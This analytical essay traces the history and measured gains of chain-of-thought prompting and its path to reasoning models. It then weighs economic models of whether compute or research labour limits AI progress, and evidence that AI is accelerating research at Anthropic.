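Some large gains in AI capability have come from elicitation, which means getting better performance from an already trained model through prompting, tools or light further training. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On some tests, this improved a model as much as training it with nine times the compute would have.

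### How step-by-step prompting works

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The researchers showed the model a solved problem about tennis balls, then asked how many apples were left. When the solved problem gave only the final answer, the model answered 27. When it also gave the working (5 balls plus 2 cans of 3 balls is 5 + 6 = 11), the model worked through the apple problem in the same way, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

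Writing out intermediate steps helps because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before it produces each token. A model that has to answer at once must fit the whole problem into that limit. Writing out the steps gives it more calculation and lets it use earlier steps in later ones. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, adds that errors compound across steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability P, the whole solution succeeds with probability Pⁿ. For a five-step problem, that is 59 per cent when P is 90 per cent and 95 per cent when P is 99 per cent. A prompt that makes each step a little easier can therefore make a correct final answer much more likely.

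Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples and tried them on models ranging from 350 million parameters to 540 billion, the size of Google's PaLM. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, PaLM scored 17.9 per cent with ordinary examples and 56.9 per cent with worked ones. The previous best was 55 per cent, from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions.

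"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested whether writing out reasoning before answering helps just because the model produces more tokens. When models instead wrote a row of dots the same length as the equation the problem required, scores hardly changed from those for answering directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. The dots took less compute than full written reasoning, so the control was imperfect, but the results suggest that the content of the steps matters.

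Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the worked examples weren't essential. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it for a final answer. These are their results for a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions:

| Test | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) |
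|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Tracking a coin through four possible flips | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| AddSub (simple addition and subtraction) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The same sentence raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer raised it further, to 70.1 per cent.

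Some of the gains from reasoning depended on how the researchers asked for the direct answer. A plainer request raised the direct score on the coin problem from 12.8 to 53.8 per cent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised the direct score from 12.7 to 54.3 per cent, which turned a 42-point gain from reasoning into a 2-point loss. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K barely changed.

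### Who found it first

According to *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of GPT-3 discovered the trick in July 2020, long before either paper and about two months after OpenAI announced the model. They had access through OpenAI's programming interface or through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed at most simple multiplication problems, but it could often solve them if the user set up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the steps.

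An early online post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes a more elaborate version. The post used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to propose a way of adding a list of numbers, then had one copy of the model pick out the next number while another kept a running total. The prompts were hard to get right, and the model made mistakes with larger sums.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues at Google trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" (*Show Your Work*, 2021). To add 29 and 57, for instance, a model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Above a certain size, models trained this way could add numbers of up to eight digits, while models trained without the scratchpad couldn't, even at 1 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

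The scratchpad also helped a 137-billion-parameter model evaluate polynomials, raising its accuracy from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent with four examples in the prompt. After further training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 per cent with the scratchpad and 31.8 per cent without it. But when Nye and colleagues had only a few hundred human-written Python programs to train on, a model that traced each program line by line predicted 5 per cent of the results correctly, against 10 per cent for one that answered directly.

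These discoveries weren't all independent. Wei and colleagues cited the scratchpad work and a 2017 project that used written explanations to solve word problems, and Kojima and colleagues built directly on Wei's results. But other people would have known about the trick even if Wei's team had never published.

People found the idea quickly, but it took time to spread. Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* points out that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before Wei's, and treats the delay as an example of people learning late what a public model could do. Hobbyists had already shown that the trick could work. Wei and colleagues' contribution, which was probably harder to replace than the idea itself, was to measure it on standard tests across many models and rule out some other explanations.

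### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gains of chain-of-thought prompting and more than a dozen similar techniques. They usually looked for a small model that did better with the technique than a larger model from the same family did without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain.

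On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the larger model took about 9 times the compute. The prompting was therefore equivalent to at least a 9-fold increase in training compute on this benchmark. Training the larger model took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ more FLOP, which would cost roughly $4 million on H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak, at $2 an hour each.

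Where the data included no such pair, Davidson and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a score. They applied this to a verifier, a model that grades candidate solutions so that the system can submit the best one. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

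| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
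| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| A program that has the model write, test and revise code | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the estimates in the full survey lie between about 5 and 30, and many are lower bounds. Any extra training typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. That figure excludes human labour, which was sometimes substantial. For the improved verifier, people had to judge 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours even at five seconds each.

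This is the best evidence that ideas are the binding constraint. With the same chips, training data and parameters, a prompt that anyone could type improved results on some tests as much as a training run costing millions of dollars more. Training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, so a ninefold gain is equivalent to about a year and a half of growth.

### The trick needed a large model

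Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting improved results only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did without the prompting.

The users who found the trick needed hardly any compute of their own, but they relied on the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-3. They found it about two months after the first model on which it worked came out, as the compute view predicts. Once a capable enough model is available, thousands of people can try things on it, and somebody soon finds a trick this simple.

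Scale alone wasn't enough either. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved fewer than one in five GSM8K problems when the examples in its prompt didn't include reasoning steps. On many such tests, scores barely rose with model size without those steps but rose steeply with them. Chain-of-thought prompting and compute were complements here, as with scale-dependent improvements to pre-training such as the Transformer.

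*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the model size needed for the technique has fallen as developers have learned to train models for step-by-step reasoning. Developers can also use distillation to pass the ability to models with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. These later ideas partly removed the need for scale, though someone still has to train the large model before distilling it.

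### Gains on chosen benchmarks

Like other compute-equivalent gains, the ninefold figure holds only for particular tasks. Wei and colleagues found little or no benefit on problems that took a single step. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found that, overall, chain-of-thought prompts didn't raise the scores of GPT-4 and two other models on pattern-finding puzzles.

The figure of 9 is also probably too high because Google trained the largest PaLM on far too little text for its size, about 1.4 tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. That made extra compute look less useful than it could have been. If the corrected Chinchilla formula applies to PaLM, a series of models with a better balance of parameters and training text would have achieved the same fall in loss with about 5 times the compute instead of 9. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged the problem,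 and found much smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with results from a newer family of models.

Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, as judged by human raters. But OpenAI had trained it specifically to please such raters, and it showed no gain on many other language tests. A huge gain can also just mean that extra pre-training barely helps with a task. The straight-line assumption gave one combination of cleaner data and majority voting a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible.

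The gains from separate techniques probably overlap, as with changes to pre-training. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns when several techniques help with the same task, though few studies had tested them together.

Some of these techniques use more compute to run a model in place of more compute to train it. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated many candidate programs and submitted the most promising. Having a small version generate a million candidates instead of a thousand improved it more than training it with about 100 times as much compute did. Generating and sorting so many programs was an idea, but most of this gain came from running the model 1,000 times as often.

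Running a model a few hundred times takes very little compute compared with training it, so it is well worth doing for someone who wants one answer to a hard question. But a company that serves millions of users has to pay for the extra compute on every request. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore eased the shortage of training compute partly by increasing the demand for compute to serve users.

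### From prompting to reasoning models

Developers soon began training models to do what the prompt had asked for. In 2022 researchers trained a model on its own written reasoning, which improved its mathematics scores. By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, training on such data was standard. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems at length before answering. When a program can check the final answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding, a model can train on huge numbers of problems without people writing out the steps.

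Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would have achieved, which is close to the figure for the original prompt. The two gains may overlap, since ordinary models could already write out their reasoning when asked. Other companies had comparable reasoning models within months.

Progress since then has been rapid. In 2025 a team at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles became complex enough. Soon afterwards, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem at the first attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). These successes combined the original idea with years of further research, much more training and stronger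 underlying models, so they can't all be attributed to a technique that takes little compute.

Reasoning training has also become expensive. The early prompts needed no training, and the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed mostly took a fraction of a per cent of the compute used to train the original model. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, as xAI did for Grok 4. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also spending billions of dollars on data. Part of this goes on reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model can practise and a program can score.

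A discovery that once cost almost nothing thus created a new use for compute and paid labour. This helps those who see ideas as the constraint explain why capabilities kept improving in 2025 even though, as Anson Ho observes for Epoch AI, training compute hardly grew. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason, and data for reasoning training fits both explanations.

### What the prompt still adds

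Asking a current model to think step by step often makes little difference, because it already does so. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that this had distorted earlier measurements of the prompt's benefit. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, the model could write out its reasoning even in the "direct answer" condition. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

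They then compared step-by-step answers with direct answers, which they either requested or forced the model to give immediately. The most accurate of their 36 models was a commercial one with its built-in reasoning switched off. Chain-of-thought prompting improved its score by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. This suggests that the instruction to reason step by step had become nearly redundant, although the written reasoning was still valuable.

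Using forced answers as the baseline changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs, and it reduced the apparent advantage of stronger models. The benefit may therefore appear to grow with scale partly because models differ in how well they obey an instruction to answer directly. That doesn't explain the early results, in which small models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. The test is also getting harder to run, because users can no longer switch off reasoning in the leading companies' flagship models.

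Written reasoning may be only one way round a Transformer's fixed number of layers. Nye and colleagues cite work from 2016 on networks that vary how long they compute before answering. In September 2026, a news report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) described OpenAI's Astra model as using "recurrent depth". With this kind of design, a model can run the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it does more of its reasoning without writing it down. If nobody had thought of chain-of-thought prompting, this idea could have brought some of the same benefit. But it reached a leading model about six years after GPT-3's users found the technique, so the field might have had to wait a long time for it.

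## Economic models of research with scarce compute

Economists model research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. When this model is applied to AI, much of the dispute over compute and ideas depends on one number, the elasticity of substitution between researchers' effort and research compute. Nobody has measured that number well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it in two ways from one dataset and got opposite answers.

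### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu write the pace of algorithmic progress as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The function F combines the two inputs into a single quantity of research effort:

F(K, L) = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency: doubling it halves the training compute needed for a given result |
| dA/dt | The rate at which A improves |
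| K | Research compute |
| L | Research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it |
| σ | The elasticity of substitution between K and L |
| γ | The weight of compute relative to labour, between 0 and 1 |
| λ | A discount, at most 1, for people working in parallel and duplicating each other's work |
| φ | The effect of past progress on the difficulty of further progress |
| θ | A constant that sets the overall speed |

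Dividing the first equation by A gives the proportional rate of growth, θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ. If φ is below 1, the same research effort produces slower proportional growth as A rises. For example, if φ is 0 and λ is 1, then after a tenfold improvement in algorithms, researchers need ten times the effort to keep improving them by the same percentage each year.

In such cases, economists say that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented the pattern in 2020 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points to easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. A company with enough chips this year may therefore need more next year just to maintain its pace.

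### Unlimited labour and a fixed stock of chips

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ)·K, which only more compute can raise. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ·L^(1−γ), and extra labour always raises effort, with diminishing returns but no ceiling. When σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and researchers could in principle make progress with no chips at all.

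The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight and λ is 1.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The results differ by a factor of less than 2.5 with ten times the labour, but by more than 100 with a thousand times the labour. People who disagree strongly about σ can therefore roughly agree on what a larger research staff would achieve, but expect very different results from millions of AI researchers.

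The elasticity also determines whether the binding constraint changes. At an elasticity of 0.71, 1 per cent more of either input initially adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. After labour grows tenfold, 1 per cent more labour adds about 0.28 per cent, while 1 per cent more compute adds 0.72 per cent.

The time-horizon model that Whitfill and colleagues used amounts to setting γ to 1, so that hiring more researchers adds nothing. They chose this partly because it simplified the calculation.

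### One dataset and two answers

Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much research each company produced, so they inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher. The strength of that response gives the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to compute prices raises compute per researcher by about 2 per cent. The data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Measuring compute in FLOP gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

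That calculation treats an experiment of a given size as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But an experiment that was large compared with the models of 2014 may reveal little about those of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried replacing K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They divided the company's research compute by the training compute of its leading models, then multiplied the result by a factor x. The factor is 1 if only full-size runs are informative, and 1,000 if researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the two inputs are perfect complements.

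The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 300 times as much research compute per researcher. Measured in FLOP, this is a very strong response to the lower price and implies an elasticity of about 2.5. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 300-fold. A near-frontier experiment then costs 30 times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher. Measured in experiments, it hasn't responded to the higher price, which implies an elasticity of zero.

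The choice between these measures depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. An idea that lets researchers trust smaller runs raises x, so it gives every company that adopts it more useful experiments on the same chips.

The data can't settle the choice, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate reflects how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, and contains no independent evidence about experiments.

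Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point instead to Epoch AI's estimate that final training took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in this ratio would not bias the estimates if it were the same factor every year, because the regression's constant would absorb it, but a ratio that changed as companies grew could seriously bias both estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

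When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. Their method also assumes that companies can buy whatever mix of inputs is cheapest. A company that can't find enough good researchers may buy chips instead, even if it would learn more from extra staff.

### How soon compute would become a bottleneck

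The elasticity matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. Such acceleration without additional hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, an elasticity below 1 prevents such an explosion unless ideas get easier to find (φ above 1).

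In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute would probably not hold back such an explosion until late. He was responding to critics who apply elasticities of substitution from the rest of the economy to AI research. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this value would limit AI software progress to about 6 times its present rate, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers. The range of economic estimates he considered gives limits of roughly 2 to 100 times.

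Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the failing ones early and optimise every piece of software, whereas a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from extra thinking. Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Over longer periods, economies behave as if the elasticity were close to 1, perhaps because firms redesign production around whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

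Davidson concludes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says the predictions within that range don't differ significantly until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but this seems to understate the difference. By his own formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds progress up 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only 10-fold at 0.83, so a shortage of chips could already be slowing progress by a factor of three. Davidson put the chance of a very large explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on existing hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

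Near-frontier experiments pose a problem for Davidson's argument. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a fixed ability. But its best possible model improves too, so the number of experiments it can run at that level stays the same. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

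This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the number of chips were fixed. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured progress to methods whose gains grow with compute. Larger training runs may therefore have kept the measured rate of progress high while experiments became scarcer, and a company with a fixed number of chips would lose that benefit.

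*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute. An ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. A slow company has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and only a week. The essay guesses that the ordinary company would match the slow company's progress in a tenth of a year or less. An automated company has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best, and the equivalent of 50 years to work. If losing that much labour slows progress at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor, and the essay's best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

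The essay acknowledges that the comparison may not be symmetrical. A wheat farmer with a balanced supply of land and water loses far more from having a hundredth of the water than he gains from having a hundred times as much. According to the essay, AI research probably doesn't depend on such a balance, since its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without labour becoming the only limit. One commenter replied that if the real input is near-frontier experiments, it hasn't grown in the same way. Another pointed out that today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A field that had always had few researchers and plentiful chips would have automated more of its work, so the slow company would do better in such a field than in the thought experiment.

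### A rule of thumb for moderate changes

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a simpler rule, in which

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. With exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, ten times the labour with the same chips makes progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Doubling research compute alone raises the pace by 37 per cent (a factor of 2^0.45), and doing both makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. A company that lost half its research compute would need about 76 per cent more labour to keep the same pace.

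The exponents come from judgement, not a statistical fit. In an earlier calculation, Greenblatt used 0.5 for both inputs and noted that a survey behind the forecast AI 2027 implied about 0.43 for compute. He expected a fivefold cut in compute to roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and a compute exponent of 0.45 matches that guess. METR (2026), in a note on Anthropic, guessed that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the pace of research and development, which also implies a labour exponent of about 0.55.

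In that earlier calculation, labour meant how fast researchers work. Extra people counted for less because large groups duplicate effort. With Greenblatt's discount, ten times as many people count as about three times the labour, and under the rule the pace then increases only 1.9-fold.

Company budgets suggest a smaller role for labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's exponent should equal its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a labour exponent of one third, ten times the labour would make progress only 2.2 times as fast. But companies can't buy researchers who think ten times as fast, so their spending may understate what such researchers would add.

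Speeding up one kind of work also produces a smaller speed-up overall. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms.

Greenblatt's rule is most useful for changes of this moderate size. Its exponents stay the same however lopsided the inputs become, so it cannot represent a hard bottleneck. Using it to predict the effect of a million AI researchers therefore assumes that compute sets no ceiling on progress.

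### When AI systems supply the labour

Two papers from autumn 2026 look more closely at what happens when AI systems do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly one round of improvement feeds into the next. They don't choose a formula for F, because nobody knows how AI and human researchers will combine.

In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three responses exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The second is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point on that index. Given the other two values,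 this rise must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That estimate is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may add more per point.

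Scarce compute can weaken this loop even after it passes the threshold. As AI researchers improve and the chips for experiments stay fixed, each further point of capability may add less research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case of scale-dependent progress, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the company trains on more compute. But they note that progress may not depend on scale in this way if chips are fixed. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because training runs kept growing, and with fixed chips they might look for methods that work well in small ones.

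A test on the nanoGPT speedrun suggests that more AI labour doesn't yet replace human researchers. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that earlier models had combined. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires fast progress in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise output at most 5.9-fold, however efficient it became. If only capability improves, a company has to spread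 the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on capability and on efficiency, each of which must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. On this account, the most important ideas are those that make AI run on less compute, because they let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers.

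The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process. This omission may also affect the estimated return of 1.07. Tadepalli calculates it by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, including experimental compute, grows threefold. With that figure, the return falls to 0.84 and the acceleration fades.

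Neither figure counts everyone who contributed. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that measures of company labour and compute omit research done elsewhere. Some of the efficiency gains credited to the companies' researchers and chips therefore came from ideas that outsiders published.

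## What has been observed inside AI companies

AI systems that do research work offer a test of whether researchers or chips were limiting progress. A company can seldom double its research staff in a few months, but a better model can multiply the existing staff's output, while new chips arrive only as fast as suppliers deliver them. Progress should speed up if labour was scarce, but hardly change if researchers already had more good ideas than they could test.

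In the economic models, ten times the labour speeds research up noticeably even when compute is a tight bottleneck. A clear speed-up in this test would therefore refute the view that extra labour adds nothing, but it would not show how tight the compute bottleneck is. AI labour itself runs on chips, which complicates the test, because a company that sets thousands of AI agents to work is partly turning compute into labour. Another complication is that most of that labour so far has been writing and running code rather than coming up with ideas.

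### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence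 that METR found most informative.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

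METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

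If METR is right, Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than usual. That is hard to reconcile with the view that training compute alone determines how fast AI advances, but research compute could still be the constraint.

### Whether the index shows faster research

The doubling depends partly on which models are in the data. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

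*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers another explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The best scores across the industry began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. The rate of increase in Anthropic's own scores did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace.

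On that account, the acceleration came from a known method that Anthropic was late to exploit, and AI researchers contributed little. This would also help explain the 1.4, since catching up with a rival raises a company's own rate of progress more than the industry's. But the timing fits poorly, because other companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, so Anthropic would have to have taken much longer to scale up the method than to copy it. METR also saw internal evidence about the causes, which outsiders can't assess.

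A larger model could have produced part of the gain too. Anthropic's Mythos models are bigger than its previous largest, the Opus models, and a single jump in scores when Mythos arrived can look like a steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that reading, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The index includes too few models to distinguish these accounts reliably.

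### How much more productive researchers would have to be

If AI labour doubles overall progress, research labour must have grown by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If methods used to account for a share s of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, they have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before, which is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

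She then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers are now working as if they had about ten days for every actual day.

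Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times from internal models, but such reports have a poor record. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, whose median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that research labour had actually sped up by about 1.55 times, and thought that well-informed employees would also choose a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

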